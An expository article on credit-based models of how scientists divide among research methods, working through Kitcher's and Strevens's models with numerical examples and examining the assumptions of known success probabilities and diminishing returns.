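# Known success probabilities and diminishing returns as idealizations in credit-based models of research allocation

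## How credit-based models assign researchers to methods

In the philosophy of science, credit-based models of research allocation use mathematical tools from economics to describe how researchers divide themselves among rival methods for solving a problem. Each researcher chooses their own method, considering the credit (prizes and reputation) that a discovery would bring. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) set out the approach, and Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) extended it to explain why science rewards whoever makes a discovery first. Both argue that self-interested researchers can distribute themselves among the available methods almost as well as a planner would.

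One assumption in the argument is that everyone knows how each method's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it. Another, usually made as well, is that each added person raises that chance by less than the one before. Real researchers may lack such knowledge, and real methods may not have such diminishing returns, so it matters how far the result depends on either assumption.

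### The molecule fable

Kitcher introduces the problem with a fable. A community of chemists wants to know the structure of an important molecule. They could use X-ray crystallography, inspecting the photographs to rule out possible bonding patterns, or they could guess at structures and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that an individual chemist has a better chance with X-rays, and the chemists are all rational, so they all use X-rays. Only model building could have revealed the structure, so they still have not found it. According to Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, the story is based on the search for the structure of DNA.

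Every chemist in the fable judges the odds correctly, but the community fails because they all use the same method, which might fail however many people work on it. Kitcher finds the same pattern in the history of geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical arguments seemed to show that no force could be strong enough to move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks their work made geology better off, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable at the time.

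Kitcher accepts that one could define rationality so that a rational chemist would see the danger and volunteer for the less promising method. But he regards this as an altruistic ideal that differs somewhat from what philosophers have usually meant by rationality. It also leaves open how imperfectly altruistic people would arrive at a good division. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, distinguishes which division of researchers is best from which mechanisms, such as the proposed one of credit, could bring it about.

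In the fable's neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize for solving the structure. Kitcher assumes that if a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of being the winner. A chemist's chance of winning with a method is therefore the probability that the method works, divided by the number of people using it. This chance can easily be lower for a promising method that many chemists use than for a less promising one that nobody else has chosen. Some chemists therefore leave crystallography and start building models to improve their chance at the prize, and as a result the community hedges between the two methods.

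Credit works this way because of the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider 2021) reports Strevens's version, in which the rule rewards achievement, not effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. Strevens argues that the rule, though it looks harsh on the runner-up, directs researchers efficiently wherever a second success would add little to what society gained from the first.

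### A worked example

In these models, each method has a success function, which gives the chance that the method reaches its goal for each number of researchers working on it. The table below shows success functions for two methods and six chemists, with invented numbers.

| Researchers on the method | Crystallography: chance of success | Added by the last researcher | Model building: chance of success | Added by the last researcher |
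|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

A researcher's marginal contribution is how much they raise a method's chance of success by joining it. In both methods, each additional researcher contributes less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. Each method also has a ceiling, the highest chance of success it could reach with any number of researchers. Suppose the ceiling is 0.65 for crystallography and 0.32 for model building. Methods also differ in responsiveness, which is how quickly they approach their ceilings as researchers join. Three model builders reach more than three quarters of their method's ceiling, while three crystallographers reach about two thirds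 of theirs.

One of Kitcher's simplifications is that at most one of the methods can work, so the community's overall chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. With all six chemists on crystallography, it is 0.59. Moving two of them to model building lowers crystallography's chance by 0.08 and raises model building's by 0.20, for a total of 0.71. Four on crystallography and two on model building is the optimal allocation, meaning the division that gives the community its highest chance of success.

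Splitting a community between methods is not always best. If the community had only two chemists, both should do crystallography, because their chance of success would be 0.34 together and only 0.32 if they split up. A third chemist should build models. More generally, Kitcher's formulas imply that large communities have more reason to divide, as do communities whose methods are similarly promising or respond quickly to effort.

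Chemists who only want to be on the method that finds the answer will not split four and two, whether or not they know what their colleagues are doing. A chemist who doesn't know compares a 0.20 chance of success with 0.12 and picks crystallography. If the chemist sees five colleagues already there, the comparison is 0.59 with 0.12, which favors crystallography even more.

The egoists each choose the method that offers them the most expected credit. When all six work on crystallography, each can expect 0.59 divided by six, or just under 0.10. A lone model builder could expect 0.12, so one of them switches. The remaining five can then expect 0.112 each. They stay where they are, because a second model builder would share a 0.20 chance of success with the first and expect only 0.10. The model builder also stays, because returning to crystallography would again bring just under 0.10. Five and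 one is therefore a credit equilibrium, a division in which nobody could expect more credit by switching method. It gives the community a 0.68 chance of success, well above the 0.59 of the high-minded chemists and a little below the best possible.

The shortfall arises because a planner considers what a chemist adds to each method, whereas the chemist considers an equal share of everything the group might win, including what the others would have won anyway. The fifth crystallographer adds 0.05 but would add 0.08 as a second model builder. A reward scheme that Strevens calls Marge could remove the difference by rewarding people according to their marginal contributions. Under Marge, the fifth crystallographer switches to model building, and the six chemists settle at the optimal allocation.

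Marge does better here partly because the example assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. Strevens argues that the priority rule comes closer to the optimum when both methods might succeed and the second success would be nearly worthless.

### Three assumptions

The chemists could do these sums only because the example handed them everything they needed. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, suggests picturing the model's decision-maker as a scientist just entering the field, who knows where everybody works and how each project would respond to one more person. The example also assumed a convenient shape for that response. Stated separately, the assumptions are these:

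- Every researcher knows the true success function of every method. Muldoon and Weisberg name this the success function assumption.
- Every researcher knows how many others work on each method. They call this the distribution assumption.
- Each researcher who joins a method contributes less than the one before, so that returns diminish.

Diminishing returns are a property of the methods, and hold or fail whatever anyone believes. A chemist may know that a method does not have diminishing returns, or may face one that does without knowing its success probabilities. Knowing those probabilities also does not tell her how many colleagues are already using the method. These assumptions are easy to confuse because she needs both kinds of knowledge to work out her expected credit, and because most textbook examples assume diminishing returns without comment.

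Each assumption can fail while the other two hold. Suppose first that all six egoists are back on crystallography and underestimate model building's chance of success by a third at every staffing level. Returns still diminish, and everyone still knows how many colleagues use each method. But a lone model builder's expected credit now seems to be 0.08, less than a share in crystallography, so nobody moves.

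Suppose instead that the chemists know the table but don't know what all the others are working on. Each has heard from only three of the other five, and concludes that four people in all are doing crystallography. A share then seems to be worth 0.51 divided by four, or about 0.13. This is more than 0.12, so again nobody moves.

In the final case, the researchers have complete knowledge of both kinds, but model building needs a critical mass, a number of researchers below which added effort does little to raise the chance of success. One model builder has a 0.01 chance of success, two have 0.03 and three have 0.22. The community's chance of success would be 0.66 if it split evenly between the two methods, compared with 0.59 if everyone used the other method. Although everyone knows this, no one leaves the other method, because the first to switch would go from a nearly 0.10 chance of getting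 the credit to 0.01.

All of these communities end up with the same division and the same 0.59, so an observer who saw only the division could not tell which assumption had failed, though the remedies differ. Chemists who underrate model building need better estimates, and those who have lost track of their colleagues need something like a register of who is working on what. Neither remedy would help when a method needs a critical mass, because several people have to move at once. Kitcher suggests that heads of laboratories could bring this about by taking their students with them.

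The main papers also treat known success probabilities and diminishing returns as separate assumptions, though not always explicitly. Kitcher analyzes one success function with diminishing returns and another with a critical mass, and in both cases the researchers know the function. Strevens requires diminishing returns. Muldoon and Weisberg vary what researchers know, and say their conclusions do not depend on whether returns diminish throughout.

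### Idealizations and how to test them

An idealization is an assumption that a modeller knows is false but makes to keep a model simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists frictionless planes and omniscient agents among its standard examples. A chemist who is assumed to know every success function exactly is omniscient in that limited respect. Diminishing returns are a less clear case because the assumption may be true of some methods, and it is an idealization only when a modeller applies it to methods for which it is false.

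Kitcher defends the assumption of known probabilities as an idealization, like the frictionless planes of mechanics. Scientists have a rough sense of when too many people are using a method, or when it needs more people to make progress. The model replaces these judgments with numbers. Kitcher asks for no more freedom than philosophers who study how evidence supports theories have long taken in putting numbers on scientists' everyday judgments about which theory is more likely.

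That is a fair reason to start with such a model, but it does not settle how much to believe the results. The biologist Richard Levins raised the general worry in 1966, and Fuller (2025) restates it. With many models, it is unclear whether a result comes from the realistic assumptions or depends on an unrealistic one. Levins proposed to address this with robustness analysis, which means changing a model's assumptions one at a time to see whether its result still holds.

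The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes several kinds of changes. An analyst can alter the model's numbers, for instance by raising a ceiling in the table, or its structure, by letting researchers disagree about the table or by making a method need a critical mass of researchers. The analyst can also rebuild the model in another medium, such as a computer simulation instead of algebra, to check that the result does not depend on how the modeller wrote the problem down.

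Muldoon and Weisberg argue, against Kitcher and Strevens, that anyone who idealizes for simplicity should show either that the assumption is approximately true or that the model's main results do not depend on it. A defender could meet this reasonable demand by showing that researchers have a fair idea of their methods' prospects, or that credit divides researchers sensibly even when they do not. Muldoon and Weisberg argue, partly from simulations, that the success function assumption and the distribution assumption meet neither condition.

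An objection to an assumption must therefore show that the assumption is false and also that the error makes the allocation worse. Some errors do no harm. If the six chemists place every figure for model building a tenth too low, one of them still leaves crystallography and the community still reaches 0.68. If they place every figure a fifth too low, nobody leaves. An error can even help. Suppose the chemists' only error is to put the chance of success for two model builders at 0.23 instead of 0.20. A second chemist then leaves crystallography, neither model builder wants to return, and the community reaches the optimal allocation.

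The two halves of the test are also connected. "Approximately true" requires a limit on acceptable error, and in this example the limit lies somewhere between a tenth and a fifth. Studying the chemists' beliefs alone could not have established that limit, because it depends on how large the error can be before the result fails. Finding that out takes the kind of analysis that the other half of the test requires.

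A result that fails when some of a model's assumptions are changed may still hold where the original assumptions are close to the truth. Muldoon and Weisberg accept that the search for the structure of DNA took place in a field small enough for people to know what their colleagues were working on, but they doubt that many fields are like that.

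## What the derivations of Kitcher and Strevens require

The six chemists read their chances of success off a table. Kitcher replaces the table with formulas so that one calculation covers a community of any size. He requires a method's success function to be zero when nobody works on it, to rise as people join, and to level off at a ceiling. Even these mild requirements can fail, as the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to him, because biologists who crowd around sensitive animals may disturb the behavior they came to observe.

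Many curves meet the requirements, and Kitcher tries two. In the simpler one, returns diminish from the first researcher onward:

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

Here p(n) is the chance of success with n researchers, p is the ceiling on that chance, and k is the responsiveness. Each new researcher closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between p(n) and p. With k = 0.1 that fraction is a little under a tenth, so for a method with a ceiling of 0.6, the first researcher adds 0.057 to the chance of success and the twentieth adds 0.009.

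### The planner's allocation

Suppose there are N chemists. Crystallography has a ceiling of p₁, model building has a lower ceiling of p₂, and both have the same k. A planner puts n people on crystallography and the rest on model building, and wants p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) to be as large as possible. If the last crystallographer adds less than she would add as a model builder, the planner moves her. The moves stop when one more person would add the same to either method:

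k p₁ e^(−kn) = k p₂ e^(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives Kitcher's optimal allocation:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

The planner starts from an even split and shifts ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k) people toward the method with the higher ceiling. Suppose there are a hundred chemists, the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model building, and k = 0.1. The planner then shifts between three and four people, so about 53 chemists do crystallography and 47 build models. Their chance of success is 0.894, and no number of people could raise it above 0.9. If k is 0.02 instead, each method's chance of success rises more slowly as people join it. The planner then shifts about 17 people, which gives a split of 67 and 33 and a 0.588 chance of success.

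This calculation already uses several idealizations. Adding the two chances assumes, as before, that at most one method works. Solving for n requires knowing both ceilings and k. Stopping when the contributions match is safe for the planner only because returns diminish, so that anyone who moved after that point would add less than she gave up.

### Shares of a prize

A chemist who wants the prize compares the methods' average probabilities of success per chemist, whereas the planner compares marginal contributions. Everyone on the winning method again has an equal chance at the prize, so a crystallographer's chance is p₁(n)/n. If she became a model builder, there would be N − n + 1 of them, and her chance would be p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1). She switches if that is larger.

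Kitcher gets a simple answer by supposing that both methods are close to their ceilings. The averages are then roughly p₁/n and p₂/(N − n), and they are equal when

n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂)

The chemists therefore divide in proportion to the ceilings, about 67 and 33, for a chance of 0.888. Testing every possible move with k = 0.1 shows that the exact credit equilibrium is 68 and 32, with a chance of 0.887.

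In a footnote, Kitcher restricts the formula to cases where e^(−kp₂N/(p₁ + p₂)) is much smaller than 1, so there must be enough model builders to bring their method near its ceiling. With k = 0.1 the quantity is 0.04, but with k = 0.02 it is 0.51 and the formula no longer applies. The chemists then settle at 91 and 9, whereas the formula would still give 67, which is also the planner's number. A reader who skipped the footnote would therefore wrongly conclude that credit divides the chemists perfectly.

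| | On crystallography, k = 0.1 | Chance of success | On crystallography, k = 0.02 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 53 | 0.894 | 67 | 0.588 |
| Credit equilibrium | 68 | 0.887 | 91 | 0.552 |
| Everyone on crystallography | 100 | 0.600 | 100 | 0.519 |

Credit produces nearly all of the gain a planner could achieve over leaving everyone on crystallography if the methods respond quickly, and about half of it if they respond slowly.

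The result at k = 0.1 is good in large part because there are so many chemists. The 68th crystallographer adds 0.00007 to the community's chance of success and would add 0.0012 as a model builder, more than sixteen times as much. Credit draws her to the less useful method, but this barely lowers the community's chance because both methods are almost saturated. Any division with between 32 and 75 people on crystallography gives at least 0.875. If every chemist chose a method by tossing a coin, the community's chance would average 0.893 at k = 0.1 and 0.567 at k = 0.02. Both averages are higher than the credit equilibrium achieves, and tossing a coin requires no knowledge of either method.

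This result is only weak support for assigning scientists by coin toss. If model building had a ceiling of 0.05 and k were 0.02, the planner and the prize-seekers would both leave everyone on crystallography, with a 0.519 chance of success, and tossing coins would reduce that chance to 0.410. But the result does mean that outperforming a community with everyone on one method is an easy standard to meet.

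Diminishing returns also ensure that the chemists reach the same equilibrium from any starting division. Kitcher calls such an equilibrium attainable. When each new person adds less than the one before, a method's average return per person falls as people join it, so a crowded method becomes less attractive and a neglected one more attractive.

But they reach it only if they move one at a time. Suppose everyone starts on crystallography with k = 0.1. A lone model builder could expect 0.029, nearly five times a crystallographer's 0.006. If all hundred noticed this and switched at the same time, they would all be building models.

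### A mistaken ceiling

Suppose everyone, including the planner, believes that model building's ceiling is 0.15 when it is really 0.3. The planner's formula contains the logarithm of p₁/p₂, so halving p₂ moves only three or four more people to crystallography when k = 0.1. The planner now assigns 57 people to crystallography, and the true chance of success is still 0.894.

The prize-seekers divide according to the ratio itself, which they now take to be four to one. Kitcher's formula would put 80 of them on crystallography. The exact equilibrium puts 83 there, which gives a true chance of success of 0.845. The difference grows with the size of the community. Among a thousand chemists, the same error would still move only three or four of those the planner assigns, but about 130 of the prize-seekers.

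Errors reduce the chance of success more when methods are slow. With k = 0.02, the planner assigns 85 people to crystallography because of the error, which lowers the chance from 0.588 to 0.568. The prize-seekers abandon model building altogether, which lowers it to 0.519.

A much smaller error than half has the same effect. With k = 0.02, a lone model builder can expect more credit than a crystallographer only if people believe that model building's ceiling is above 0.262. If they put it at 0.26, which is 13 percent too low, all hundred do crystallography. A planner with the same belief would assign 71 people to crystallography and lose less than 0.001 in the chance of success. Even when everyone knows the true figures, a method with a ceiling between about 0.08 and 0.262 gets no researchers, though a planner would assign it some.

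The argument about credit therefore depends much more on the success function assumption than the calculation of the optimum does. Some errors help the prize-seekers, because too few of them choose model building to begin with. If k = 0.1 and they believed the ceiling was 0.39, they would divide 61 to 39, and their chance of success would rise from 0.887 to 0.893.

### A method that needs a critical mass

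Kitcher grants that his first curve may not be realistic. For methods that need a critical mass, he borrows an S-shaped curve from the study of population growth:

p(n) = p(3n² − 2n³/kN)/(k²N²) when n is less than kN, and p(n) = p from there on

He reuses the letter k for a different quantity, the fraction of the whole community that a method needs to reach its ceiling, so a more responsive method has a lower k. Marginal contributions grow until half of the required kN people have joined and the method is halfway to its ceiling, and then they shrink.

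If k is below one half, there are enough people to bring both methods to their ceilings, and any division that does so is optimal. If k is between one half and 1, the planner assigns crystallography slightly fewer people than it needs to reach its ceiling, because the last few would add almost nothing there. If k is 1 or more, everyone should work on the method with the higher ceiling.

If each method needs 30 people, with the same hundred chemists and the same ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3, every division with at least 30 on each method has a 0.9 chance of success. One of these divisions, 67 and 33, is also a credit equilibrium, so credit can support a perfect allocation in this case, although it could not with the first curve.

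The chemists may never reach that division. If all hundred work on crystallography, each can expect 0.6 divided by 100, or 0.006. Someone who left to build models alone could expect 0.00098, about a sixth as much, so nobody leaves and the community's chance of success stays at 0.6. If seven left together, each could expect 0.0059, still slightly too little, but eight could expect 0.0066 each. A ninth model builder could then expect 0.0072, against 0.0065 for staying, and people would keep switching until 33 were building models.

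The same arithmetic can leave everyone on the worse method. If a hundred model builders can expect 0.003 each and a lone crystallographer could expect only 0.002, nobody switches alone. The community's chance of success then stays at 0.3, although two people switching together would be enough to start the move. Both traps arise because a method's average chance per person rises as the first people join it. Diminishing returns corrected imbalances by making a method more attractive when fewer people used it. Here the effect is reversed, so a method that nobody uses remains unattractive for that reason.

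Kitcher's remedy was for laboratory directors to take their students with them when they switched. In the example, laboratories of eight would be just large enough for this to work. The first to switch would gain a little, and the second would gain much more, expecting 0.0103 per member instead of the 0.0065 it would expect by staying. Four laboratories would switch. A fifth would stay, because switching would lower its expected return from 0.0088 per member to 0.0075. The community would then be divided 68 to 32 and have its full 0.9 chance of success.

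The directors need to know more than the chemists did under the first curve, where each chemist needed the value of p₂(n) only for one more model builder than there already was. A director has to know what eight people could do with a method nobody is working on. A director who thought model building needed 60 people to reach its ceiling, when it needs 30, would expect a success probability of 0.0018 per person and leave the group where it is. Group moves solve the coordination problem only if somebody knows roughly how large the critical mass is.

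Kitcher concludes that communities fall into the trap when they are too big, or more exactly when kN is too big. The more exact version is better, because a larger community needs more people to make a method work only if, as in his formula, k is a fixed fraction. If model building needs 30 people however many chemists there are, a larger community is less likely to be trapped. With 614 chemists on crystallography, each one's share is so low that even one who switches to model building alone gains.

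### Equal marginal contributions

Strevens sets up the problem without choosing a particular success function, the curve that relates a program's resources to its chance of success. *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw 2018) sets out Strevens's assumptions. Each research program has one goal, which it either reaches completely or not at all. Its chance of success depends on the resources it receives and on its intrinsic potential. One program has more potential than another if it would have the better chance at every level of investment. The success functions do not change over time, and a central planner always knows them.

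Strevens then adds diminishing returns. If m(n) is what one more researcher adds to a program that already has n, the optimal allocation satisfies

m₁(n) = m₂(N − n)

This condition also produced the planner's formula above, but here it does not assume the exponential form. It applies to any pair of success functions with diminishing returns, provided that the overall chance of success is the sum of the programs' chances.

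As Shaw notes, this step depends on the assumption of diminishing returns. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods with increasing returns, each of which has a 0.004n² chance of success when n researchers work on it.

- Five on each method: the total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and one more person would add 0.044 to either.
- Ten on one method: the total is 0.4.

The condition holds at five and five, which is the worst of all the possible divisions.

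Diminishing returns also reduce how much the planner has to know. When returns diminish, a planner who knows only what one more person would currently add to each method can be sure of reaching the optimum by moving people one at a time. Without diminishing returns, this procedure may stop at a poor allocation, and the planner has to know both success curves in full to rule that out. Dropping diminishing returns therefore makes it more demanding to assume that the planner knows the success functions.

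Strevens accepts that the planner may not know the programs' potentials. According to Shaw, Strevens writes that optimality "may be out of reach" for anyone who cannot know them, and he regards this as an obstacle for every method of allocation, not just his own.

### Marge and the priority rule

The Marge scheme rewards researchers for their marginal contributions. A researcher and the planner therefore agree about which method she should work on when the methods cannot both succeed and returns diminish.

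That agreement requires fine judgment. In the example with k = 0.02, the 67th crystallographer adds about 0.003 to a chance of 0.44. A chemist who only wants an equal share would hardly notice a one percent error in her estimate of the 0.44. But if she subtracts one estimate from another to find her own contribution, an error of that size could be larger than the contribution.

Under Marge, the hundred chemists also escape the critical-mass trap. When all of them do crystallography, the method has far more than the 30 people it needs and the last person contributes nothing, so the first model builder would earn more credit for even a tiny contribution. The escape depends on that saturation. If there were only 25 chemists and all of them built models, their chance of success would be 0.278. The last to join would have added 0.009 and the first crystallographer would add only 0.002, so under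 Marge they would all keep building models, even though their chance would be 0.556 if they all did crystallography.

Strevens's argument for the priority rule starts with the case in which both research programs can succeed. If the programs pursue independent goods, such as a cancer cure and the discovery of the Higgs boson, a planner can add their expected benefits. If they seek the same discovery, the planner must subtract the probability that both succeed, because the second success adds nothing.

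A model builder's success is redundant whenever crystallography also works. Crystallography is more likely to work, so the model builders' effort is more often redundant than the crystallographers', and the planner should shift people toward crystallography. Under Marge, researchers still get credit for redundant successes. The priority rule gives no credit to whoever comes second, so it pushes researchers toward crystallography, as the planner wants.

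We can work out how far it pushes them for the hundred chemists with k = 0.02, if the two methods now succeed or fail independently. A planner who sees no value in a second success puts about 81 people on crystallography, for a 0.530 chance that at least one method works. Under Marge, 67 work on it, for a chance of 0.524. For the priority rule, suppose that a coin toss decides who was first when both methods work, and that the winners share the credit in proportion to their contributions, as they do in Strevens's analysis according to Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017). About 72 people then work on crystallography, for a chance of 0.528. The priority rule does better than Marge, as Strevens argues, and closes more than half of the small gap between Marge and the planner.

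The result depends on how the winners share the credit. If they share it equally, as in Kitcher's model, the expected credit is 0.0044 for a lone model builder and 0.0052 for a crystallographer, so nobody builds models and the chance of success falls to 0.519. The priority rule determines which group gets the credit, but Strevens's argument also requires a rule for dividing it within the group. Better information would not help, because everyone in this example already knows both success functions exactly.

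### Conditions outside the success functions

Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognize whether an answer is correct, and Strevens's subtraction of double successes relies on a similar assumption. Romero objects that journals award priority without anyone repeating the work. In psychology, one large project replicated only around 39 percent of published findings, and scientists at Amgen confirmed 11 percent of 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research. If a first success may be false, a second team that reaches the same answer has contributed something, and a planner who subtracts the full value of the second success will put too few people on the second method.

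The derivations also require the community to know who made a discovery first. Rubin and Schneider point out that in Strevens's model prestige goes automatically to the winner, while in practice it builds up as individual scientists credit whomever they associate with a discovery. James Sakoda's model of segregation appeared one issue before Thomas Schelling's in the same journal, and grew out of a dissertation written twenty years earlier, but social scientists still name the model after Schelling. A researcher in Sakoda's position who calculates her expected credit from the success functions alone will overestimate it.

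Both models also fix the methods in advance, which Muldoon and Weisberg list among the assumptions. Shaw adds that by giving each program a single goal, Strevens leaves out discoveries that people make while looking for something else. Strevens replies that a program could have several success functions, though this would make the mathematics harder. That would cover additional goals known in advance, but would hardly cover unexpected discoveries.

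A less obvious omission is time. Kitcher assumes that the two methods' chances stay in the same ratio over any period. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song 2016) models a race in which each researcher has a constant chance of solving the problem per unit of time. If the researchers are equally able, the chance that somebody has solved it by a given date follows the first curve with a ceiling of 1, and k is proportional to the time allowed. If the two methods in the example work this way below their own ceilings, k = 0.02 and k = 0.1 could describe the same chemists after one year and after five. With 67 on crystallography and 33 on model building, crystallography would be three times as likely to have succeeded after one year, but only twice as likely after five. The best division is therefore undefined until someone chooses a deadline. It would be 67 and 33 for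 a deadline of one year, and 53 and 47 for five.

Finally, Kitcher leaves out differences in talent and takes the number of researchers as given. Bergstrom and colleagues relax both restrictions by letting researchers of unequal ability decide whether to enter a race for one problem. In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol have abilities of 10, 5 and 4, the prize is worth 20, and everyone who enters pays a fixed cost of 4 and gives up other work. With Alice in the race, Bob and Carol can each gain by entering only if the other stays out, so there are two equilibria, Alice with Bob and Alice with Carol. All three know one another's abilities and every payoff, but this doesn't determine which equilibrium they will reach. Bergstrom and colleagues think Alice and Bob are the more plausible pair, because Carol would lose more than Bob by entering by mistake.

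## Why returns to research effort might diminish, and when they increase

Kitcher chose his two curves for their shapes and derived neither from an account of how research works. Returns might diminish for several reasons, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

### Duplicated effort

Researchers who work on the same problem may repeat one another's work. Suppose crystallography has a probability p of being able to reveal the molecule's structure, and that if it can, each chemist independently finds the structure with probability q. All n chemists then miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance that somebody finds it is

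p(1 − (1 − q)^n)

This is Kitcher's first curve, with k = −ln(1 − q). The ceiling is the chance that the method can work, and the responsiveness depends on one chemist's chance of success. The earlier value of k = 0.1 corresponds to a q of about 0.095. If the method works, an average of 1.9 out of twenty such chemists will make the discovery, but only the first discovery counts.

The same form appears when effort is measured in time, as in the race that Bergstrom and colleagues describe. Ten equally able people working for one year then have the same chance as one person working for ten years. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) also gives a single approach this form, but assumes that nobody knows the rate because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A failure could then mean that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. In Kitcher's terms, researchers who keep failing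 cannot easily tell a low ceiling from a low responsiveness. Their returns still diminish, because their chance of success is an average over the curves they consider possible, and an average of curves that all flatten out also flattens out.

The derivation depends on the chemists working independently. Suppose instead that one of ten candidate structures is correct, that all ten are equally likely, and that each chemist has time to test one. Ten chemists who choose at random have a 0.65 chance of finding the right one. If they divide the list among themselves, they are certain to find it, and each chemist adds the same 0.1 to the probability of success. Duplication therefore causes diminishing returns only among people who don't coordinate, and the shape of the success function depends partly on what researchers know about their colleagues' work.

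### Taking the easiest problems first

Chemists who divide the list perfectly can still face diminishing returns if they know which candidates are most likely to succeed. They will test those first, so later tests add less. If they tested in random order, each test would add the same amount on average.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a similar argument about whole research fields. In one of his examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort, and each one after that takes 5 percent more than the one before. If researchers work from easiest to hardest, they solve 49 problems with 200 units of effort, 62 with 400, 76 with 800 and 90 with 1,600. They solve about 14 more each time effort doubles, a pattern known as logarithmic returns.

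Researchers who can't tell which problems are easy might divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. They would still solve the easy ones first, though their returns would diminish more slowly. With logarithmic returns, the rate of progress after 1,000 units of effort would be a fifth of the rate after 200, but with equal division it would be about a quarter. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this difference matters much in practice. The difference arises because effort becomes concentrated on the few remaining problems, whereas real fields often find new questions as they grow.

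He assumes that difficulties vary smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The last condition fails for Kitcher's chemists, who want only one discovery. If finding the structure required solving all 100 problems, the 1,600 units of effort that would solve 90 of them would still leave the chemists without it.

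### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for a single problem. He assumes that the problem is solved once total effort reaches some unknown threshold. The success function is then the probability that the threshold is no higher than the effort spent.

Suppose researchers are sure that the threshold lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and consider every tenfold range in between equally likely to contain it. Their chance of success after z researcher-years is

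ln(z/10)/ln(1,000)

This gives a one-third chance of success after 100 researcher-years and a two-thirds chance after 1,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 200 but takes ten times as much work.

Cotton-Barratt proposes this even spread as a convenient approximation for people who do not know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty. He suggests a rough test for this: they should give no tenfold range more than a 30 percent chance of containing the threshold. The example narrowly fails the test because it gives each tenfold range a one-third chance.

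If the threshold is really 700 researcher-years, the first 699 achieve nothing and the next one solves the problem. The smooth curve with diminishing returns describes only the researchers' uncertainty about the threshold. When the chemists read their chances off a table, diminishing returns were a property of the methods, whatever anyone believed. Returns that diminish because of duplication don't depend on belief either, if success is partly a matter of luck. But for a threshold problem, the curve depends on what the researchers know. Learning more about the difficulty gives them a different curve, which may not have diminishing returns.

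It can also reverse the best allocation. Suppose a hundred chemists have ten years, or 1,000 researcher-years, and two methods that would each work with enough effort. They hold the belief above about each method's threshold, and the thresholds are independent. If they all use the same method, the chance of success is 0.67. If they split evenly, the chance that at least one method works is 0.81. But if they learned that both thresholds were 700 researcher-years, they should all use the same method, which would be certain to work, because an even split would give each method only 500.

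### Beliefs that give increasing returns

In general, a researcher-year's marginal contribution is the probability that the threshold falls within that year. Returns therefore diminish throughout only if people consider each successive year less likely to contain the threshold than the one before, and many reasonable beliefs about the threshold do not meet this condition.

| Belief about the effort needed, in researcher-years | Returns to effort |
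|---|---|
| Exactly 700 | None before 700, then complete success |
| Any amount up to 10,000, all equally likely | Constant |
| Between 10 and 10,000, every tenfold range equally likely | None up to 10, then diminishing |
| Bell curve on a log scale, with a 68 percent chance of being within a factor of 2 of 316 | Increasing up to about 196, then diminishing |
| The same, but within a factor of 7.4 of 316 | Increasing up to about 6, then diminishing |

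The last two rows have the same central estimate, but the last row describes people who are much less certain of it. Their returns begin to diminish almost immediately because they take seriously the possibility that the problem is very easy. People with a good idea of the difficulty should expect early effort to achieve little.

Cotton-Barratt gives two examples in which his logarithmic approximation fails. In the first, a project includes 1,000 units of routine work as well as a part of unknown difficulty. The first 1,000 units of effort cannot complete it, and returns may not be even roughly logarithmic just above that level. In the second, a slow method is sure to succeed after 100,000 units, and a quicker one may exist. Returns are roughly logarithmic until effort nears 100,000 units, where the chance of success jumps. If people think a quicker method is as likely to exist as not, the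 jump is at least 0.5.

### Logarithmic returns and the division of researchers

The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1982), in *Rational Allocation of Resources to Scientific Research*, had used logarithmic returns much earlier in a model of research funding. His first example is Pakistan's research budget for 1966–67, from which he takes the three largest sectors: industrial, atomic energy and agricultural research. The expected value of spending x₁, x₂ and x₃ on them is

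α log x₁ + β log x₂ + γ log x₃

where the constants add up to 1. One more rupee for the first sector adds value in proportion to α/x₁, so the planner equalizes α/x₁, β/x₂ and γ/x₃. Each sector then receives a share of the budget equal to its constant.

Suppes obtained his constants, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, by assuming that the actual budget was optimal and working backwards. Any budget would look optimal by this method, since the constants are the shares that the government chose. He suggests that someone could estimate them independently, for example from the number of papers published. He calls the logarithmic form "idealized but not wholly unrealistic" and thinks it naturally represents the expected decline in marginal value. But he accepts that critics could find it too simple, and he considers the exact function less important at that stage than the basis for comparing fields. His argument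 for the form is therefore weaker than that of Cotton-Barratt, who derives it from a description of what people don't know.

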